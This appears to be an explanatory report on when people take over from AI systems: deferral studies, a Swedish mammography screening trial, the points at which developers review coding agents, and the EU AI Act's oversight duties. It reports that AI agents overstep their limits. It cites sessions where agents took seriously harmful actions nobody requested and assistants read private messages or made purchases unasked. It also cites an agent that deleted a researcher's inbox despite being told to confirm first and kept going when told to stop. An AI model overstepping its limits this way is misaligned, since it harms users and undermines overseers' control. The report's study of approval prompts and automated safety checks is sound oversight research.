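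People could still have helped on these 122 questions, since perfect routing would have raised accuracy to 53.3%. Xu and colleagues found that, where people and the AI disagreed, people did well on simple questions that one search could answer and on signs of deception familiar from everyday fraud. The AI was better at combining several facts and at spotting technical threats. Routing by type of question might therefore work better than routing by confidence, but the researchers have not tested this.

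The study tested only lay people and a single AI model. Specialists might have known more of the answers that the AI got wrong, especially on the science questions.

### Two candidate answers, or part of the question

A designer can help people who do poorly on the questions they receive. Xu and colleagues first showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 low-confidence questions, this raised individual participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

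Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had got right, where participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, and they also found that participants favoured the first answer even when the second was correct. But participants did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong, so the main problem was that the help rarely led them to correct the AI's errors. The extra help did not improve routing, and accuracy on all 952 questions again peaked at 69.3%.

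The second method divided each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The AI answered them all and flagged those where its confidence was below 80%. People answered the flagged ones, and the AI combined everything into a final answer. This is closer to dividing a task into stages than to handing over a whole case.

On the low-confidence questions, the method was right 29.5% of the time, which was worse than people's majority answer without help. The results varied greatly by source:

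| Source | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Divided questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with web search | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long texts | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Deception (three sources) | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

On the long texts, the combined answers were 25 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but only as accurate as the AI alone. Xu and colleagues count this as a success because of the gain over people, but people received just 0.5% of the smaller questions there, so they can have contributed very little. The web-search result is better evidence for the method, since people answered almost half of the smaller questions and the combined answers beat both people and the AI, but it is still only a promising sign because it rests on 20 questions.

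The deception questions failed because the AI divided up the wrong problem. When a participant had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the smaller questions were about gardening, and none was about whether the behaviour was suspicious.

### Letting people choose what to hand over

Either the machine or the person can choose which cases to hand to the other. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested both arrangements in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using classification tasks where the AI was more accurate than people. People and the AI together did better than the AI alone only when the AI delegated cases to people.

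An earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), attributes this to a lack of "metaknowledge", meaning that people could not judge their own abilities correctly. Participants tried hard to follow a delegation strategy the researchers gave them, so dislike of algorithms did not explain the result. The AI, by contrast, improved its results even when it delegated to people who performed poorly.

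Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. A person is right in 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, and a machine is right in 75% of both. If the person keeps the easy cases and delegates the hard ones, the team is right 82.5% of the time. If the person can't tell them apart and delegates half the cases at random, the team is right 72.5% of the time, which is worse than the 75% it would get by letting the machine decide every case. This may happen even if the person carefully tries to delegate whenever the machine is more likely to be right.

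A machine that delegates needs a good measure of its own uncertainty. Fügener and colleagues' results suggest that their AI had one for that task, but Xu and colleagues show that a good measure isn't available for every task. Designers can at least test a machine's confidence on thousands of past cases before relying on it, which they can rarely do with a person's confidence.

### What people hear at the handover

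Once the machine has handed a case to a person, the designer has to decide what to tell that person about it. Bondi and colleagues studied this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI filtered out the empty photographs and handed over those whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range.

On past data, the AI was right on 97.2% of photographs and individual volunteers on 96.1%. Sending each photograph to whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. The researchers chose a rule that handed over only 1% of photographs, which would leave conservation staff about 1,000 a month to check.

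They then showed 80 of the handed-over photographs to 198 online participants. Depending on the photograph, participants learned that the AI had deferred, saw its prediction, got both messages, or got neither. The table shows how often they were right. The two figures in the last column follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
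| Not told about the deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told about the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling participants about the deferral made them more accurate. Bondi and colleagues suggest that they realised the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study did not measure how long they looked. Showing the prediction made them less accurate overall. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while correct ones raised it by only 5.1 points. Participants already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, so correct predictions could change fewer answers. They also followed the predictions more when they were less sure of their own answer. A person who receives only difficult cases will often be unsure, so automation bias can return in the cases deferred to them.

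The researchers had chosen the 80 photographs so that the AI was right about half of them, but it was right about 58% of all those it handed over. Adjusting for this reduces the harm from showing predictions from nearly two points to less than one. After the adjustment, participants' accuracy on a typical handed-over photograph is about 60%, two points above the AI's. Experienced volunteers might have done better, but an average of 96.1% on all photographs is weak evidence of how people perform on the hardest 1%.

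*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a later experiment in which withholding predictions from clinicians on some cases partly offset the harm that inaccurate AI did to their treatment decisions. But clinicians made significantly more false negative errors when they knew that the AI was abstaining. One possible explanation is that they took the absence of a prediction as a sign that little was wrong. A message that improves accuracy on wildlife photographs could therefore be dangerous in medicine, where a missed illness may do more harm than a false alarm.

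### Automating the confident cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out a handover rule from people's behaviour and then tested it on new participants. In the 2024 experiment, people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. GPT-4o, then one of the leading AI models, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of statements with an estimate of 0.7 were true.

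In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate on the screen. This gave the researchers a curve, *V*(*x*), which shows how often people are right when the estimate is *x*. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so its probability of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The AI should decide whenever that probability is higher than *V*(*x*).

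When the AI's estimate for a statement was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI did no better than chance. When the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the AI decide those statements and gave people the ones in between. In the second stage, they compared this division with other arrangements.

| Who decided | Correct |
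|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than giving them all to either one. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements made no significant difference, because an estimate near one half contains little information. In this task, almost all the benefit of combining people and AI came from deciding who should judge each statement.

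The division worked partly because it prevented under-reliance. People who saw a confident AI estimate often overruled it when they should have accepted it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting distrust of the AI by only 0.1. This fits Fügener and colleagues' finding that people misjudge their own abilities.

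People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 1 than when it was 0.5. But this only modestly reduced the quality of their own information, so overconfidence seems to have mattered more than reduced effort.

Agarwal and colleagues' rule aims only at accuracy, so it treats handovers as free. For every 100 statements, it gave people about 45 and prevented 1.6 errors compared with the AI alone. At the prices in the first example, this would save 160 in errors but cost about 360 in people's time. Handing over fewer statements could still save more than it costs, since people had a 12-point advantage when the AI's estimate was 0.5.

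In a version of the paper from August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model that could search the web. The model judged 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. The most accurate arrangement would still assign 13.9% of the statements to people, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The real gain may be smaller still, because 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked involved wrong or ambiguous official answers.

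### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest test of this kind of routing outside the laboratory is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

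Unlike in the earlier examples, the AI never made the final decision. It determined how much attention people gave each mammogram, based on the risk of cancer rather than its own uncertainty. The deferral rule can still justify this, because a second reading is more valuable where cancer is more likely, and missing a cancer is far worse than doing an extra reading.

According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group with standard double reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. If the 44% reduction counts only first and second readings, about one mammogram in eight in the AI group had two readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the false-positive rate among the first 80,033 women was 1.5% in both groups.

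A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results for 105,915 women in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

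| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher with AI than without it. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met this criterion. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the 12% reduction as a finding. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89), but Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description of the data.

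With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the fall would be about 0.6. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, but some might never have caused harm. The European experts consider a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

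The trial also can't show how much of the result came from routing. The AI system both set the number of readers and helped radiologists detect cancers in the images. The higher detection rate could have come mainly from this help, while routing saved time but didn't improve detection. Routing could even have caused radiologists to miss some cancers, with the help more than making up for them.

There is some reason to take that possibility seriously. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* analyzed past mammograms and found that the version of the AI used in MASAI would have given a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the trial's rule, more than half of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer would have had only one reader. Some of those cancers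 may not have been visible at the time, so a second reader would not necessarily have caught them.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. The AI could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design tests the AI as an extra reader but not as a way to assign cases to readers. To measure the effect of routing, a trial would need a group in which the AI sets the number of readers for each case but the radiologists see neither its score nor its marks on the images.

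## When should a person review an AI agent's work?

The handover rules described so far deal with one decision at a time. An AI agent takes many actions to complete a task, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Its supervisor has to decide when to review the work as well as whether to accept it.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to stop an online shop from charging some customers twice. The agent reads the code, proposes a plan, edits four files, runs the tests and deletes duplicate records from the payments database. This might take 60 actions, most of them harmless. The developer could review the work at four points.

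| Review point | What the developer sees | What the developer can still change | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One command, just before it runs | Whether that command runs | What a script will do once it starts |
| Approval of the plan | A summary of the intended steps | Everything, since the agent has changed nothing yet | Details missing from the plan, such as which records count as duplicates |
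| Intervention during the work | A running record of actions and output | The remaining steps | Fast actions, and anything that happens while the developer is busy elsewhere |
| Review of the result | The changed code and the test results | Whether to use the code | Actions that left no trace in the code |

If the agent is about to delete genuine payments by mistake, the developer can catch the mistake at the planning stage only if the plan includes the rule for recognising duplicates. By the time the developer reviews the code, the records are gone. The developer can prevent the deletion when asked to approve the delete command, but has to spot the mistake in one prompt out of 60.

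### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these prompts for many users with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason for the change that users approved 97% of the prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that they approved 93%.

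A high approval rate is consistent with inattention but doesn't prove it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of all commands. To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 of them (89%).

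The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the research on attention and complacency.

The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

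These results may not apply to developers at work. The testers used a test environment instead of their own projects, so a bad command could not have damaged their work. Some may have approved it because they assumed, correctly, that it would do no harm. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which could have made them more careful, but they didn't know what it measured. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, so it's unclear how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones. People who get through 50 prompts may be those who click fastest, which is another possible explanation for the decline over a session.

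Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, and the 89% depends on which commands Anthropic counted as clearly dangerous. An earlier version of the check did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than its user wanted, missing 17% of them, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm under either arrangement.

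### Prompts that people can understand

An independent experiment suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People asked to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

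Some of the unrequested actions posed little danger. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call. Excluding that call, people blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw each action described in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. They made only 18 decisions, more than a third of them about unrequested actions, and didn't have to code at the same time. The two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered most.

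The wording of an approval prompt probably matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 31 of them, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows any code in that script to run. Reading such a prompt carefully is unlikely to reveal an error, so people lose little by skipping the check. In 80 of the reports, users had turned the prompts off altogether, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

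People could also set rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts. Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for people who reviewed each action individually. Part of this gap arises because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. But even counting the actions that the rules blocked automatically, the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable.

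### Approving a plan

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of requests to approve an action. The company takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because plans are written in ordinary language and people see far fewer of them than action prompts.

However, the two percentages measure different things, because a task may involve one plan but many actions. If a user rejects 3% of prompts at random, a task with 16 prompts has about a 39% chance of at least one rejection. Real rejections probably cluster in certain tasks, so this figure is only an illustration, but users may object to about as many tasks when reviewing actions as when reviewing plans.

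People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to risk, such as preferring another method or realising that they left something out of their request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or was changing more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. If developers judge plans in the same way, many of the 39% were corrections to the agent's understanding or approach. Those corrections are valuable, since an agent that has misunderstood its task can waste an hour on harmless actions, but they don't show that users would recognise a dangerous step.

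A plan can also be convincing but wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents as daily assistants, warns that plausible plans may mislead users and may have led its participants to overlook wrong steps. An agent may also carry out a sound plan incorrectly. In the payments example, "remove duplicate charges" is a sensible step, and the agent makes its mistake only when it chooses which records to delete.

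### Stepping in during the work

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the time between Claude starting work and stopping.

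Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit, since the intervention rate almost doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

The extra interruptions may not reflect closer supervision. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can reject an action when the prompt appears. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Above all, users interrupt only for problems they notice, so the number of interruptions doesn't show how many problems they missed.

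Users interrupted Claude for reasons similar to those in the developer survey. In 32% of cases they were adding technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists was specifically about preventing harm, although some corrections may have prevented it. Claude sorted the reasons into groups, and Anthropic could not check the conversations by hand because of its privacy rules.

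Watching an agent protects against slow mistakes better than fast ones. A developer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but a command can delete a database table before anyone has read it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A stop control is useful only if it does not depend on the agent's judgement and someone can use it in time.

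### Reviewing the result

Code review, in which another developer reads changes before they become part of the shared code, is the most established of the four review points. Agents make it harder by producing changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes a developer proposes to add to the shared code.

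Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

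Reviewers did no less work than before, but there were 310 pull requests by the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment.

This did not cause any obvious fall in quality. The company accepted about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had caught little, or the automated reviews replaced them adequately. But He and colleagues had no direct data on defects, service failures or how hard the code had become to maintain, and these problems may take longer to appear. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see different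 results.

Developers' reports suggest that the pressure is widespread. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links the extra volume to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. In its survey, developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up, though those with the heaviest loads may have been the most likely to adopt it.

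Careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval of actions. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Only 20% of developers said they logged or audited the agent's actions. Without such a record, a reviewer may see that a shop's new checkout code is correct and never learn that the agent also deleted payments. These answers come from volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

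### Using fewer prompts for larger decisions

An automated check can handle most routine actions and leave people with fewer decisions. This is a form of deferral, so its value still depends on what people do with the actions sent to them. In one group in Yan's study, a model reviewed the actions first and correctly sent all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Blocking such actions until the user explicitly asks for them would protect users more, but would also stop some actions they would have welcomed.

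Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. This advice is compatible with the tester study because a developer who examines three commands on a system they know well is in a different position from a tester who has just clicked through 50. The developer may know that a database has no backup, which the automated check may be unable to find out. In the payments example, the developer could approve the plan, let the check handle the reading and testing, and personally approve the deletion after seeing a list of the affected records. If the agent copied the database first, a mistaken deletion would be reversible.

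Developers seem to want something similar. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. None of the published experiments discussed here compared this arrangement with the alternatives on real projects.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not prescribe any of the four review points. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system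 safely. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The same article lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields Annex III covers. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall within these fields, but one that repairs a shop's checkout probably would not.

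A provider could try to meet the awareness duty with a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they examine how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. The earlier experiments give their argument some support, since training about automation bias reduced only one kind of error and general reminders to check the display did not improve decisions.

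Developers who were aware of risks weren't more careful about approving agents' actions either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, and some other difference between the groups may explain the result. But the result gives no evidence that awareness was enough to make developers careful.

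The duty to help overseers interpret output has a similar weakness. In the transparency experiments, more information often helped people accept correct recommendations without helping them reject wrong ones. An overseer who understands an output may still not see that it is wrong, or may not have time to check it.

Information alone is therefore unlikely to produce effective oversight, and the Act requires more. Overseers must be able to override and stop a system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether "support" includes enough time for each case could matter as much as any explanation on the screen.

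For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Two people who each caught 60% of false matches would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. In the flight experiments, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, but those crews worked together, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from separate checks.

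Providers and employers could measure whether oversight works by planting known errors among real cases, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many the overseers catch. The test would have to use the people who do the job, at their normal workload, both early and late in a shift. It would also have to count the correct outputs they reject.
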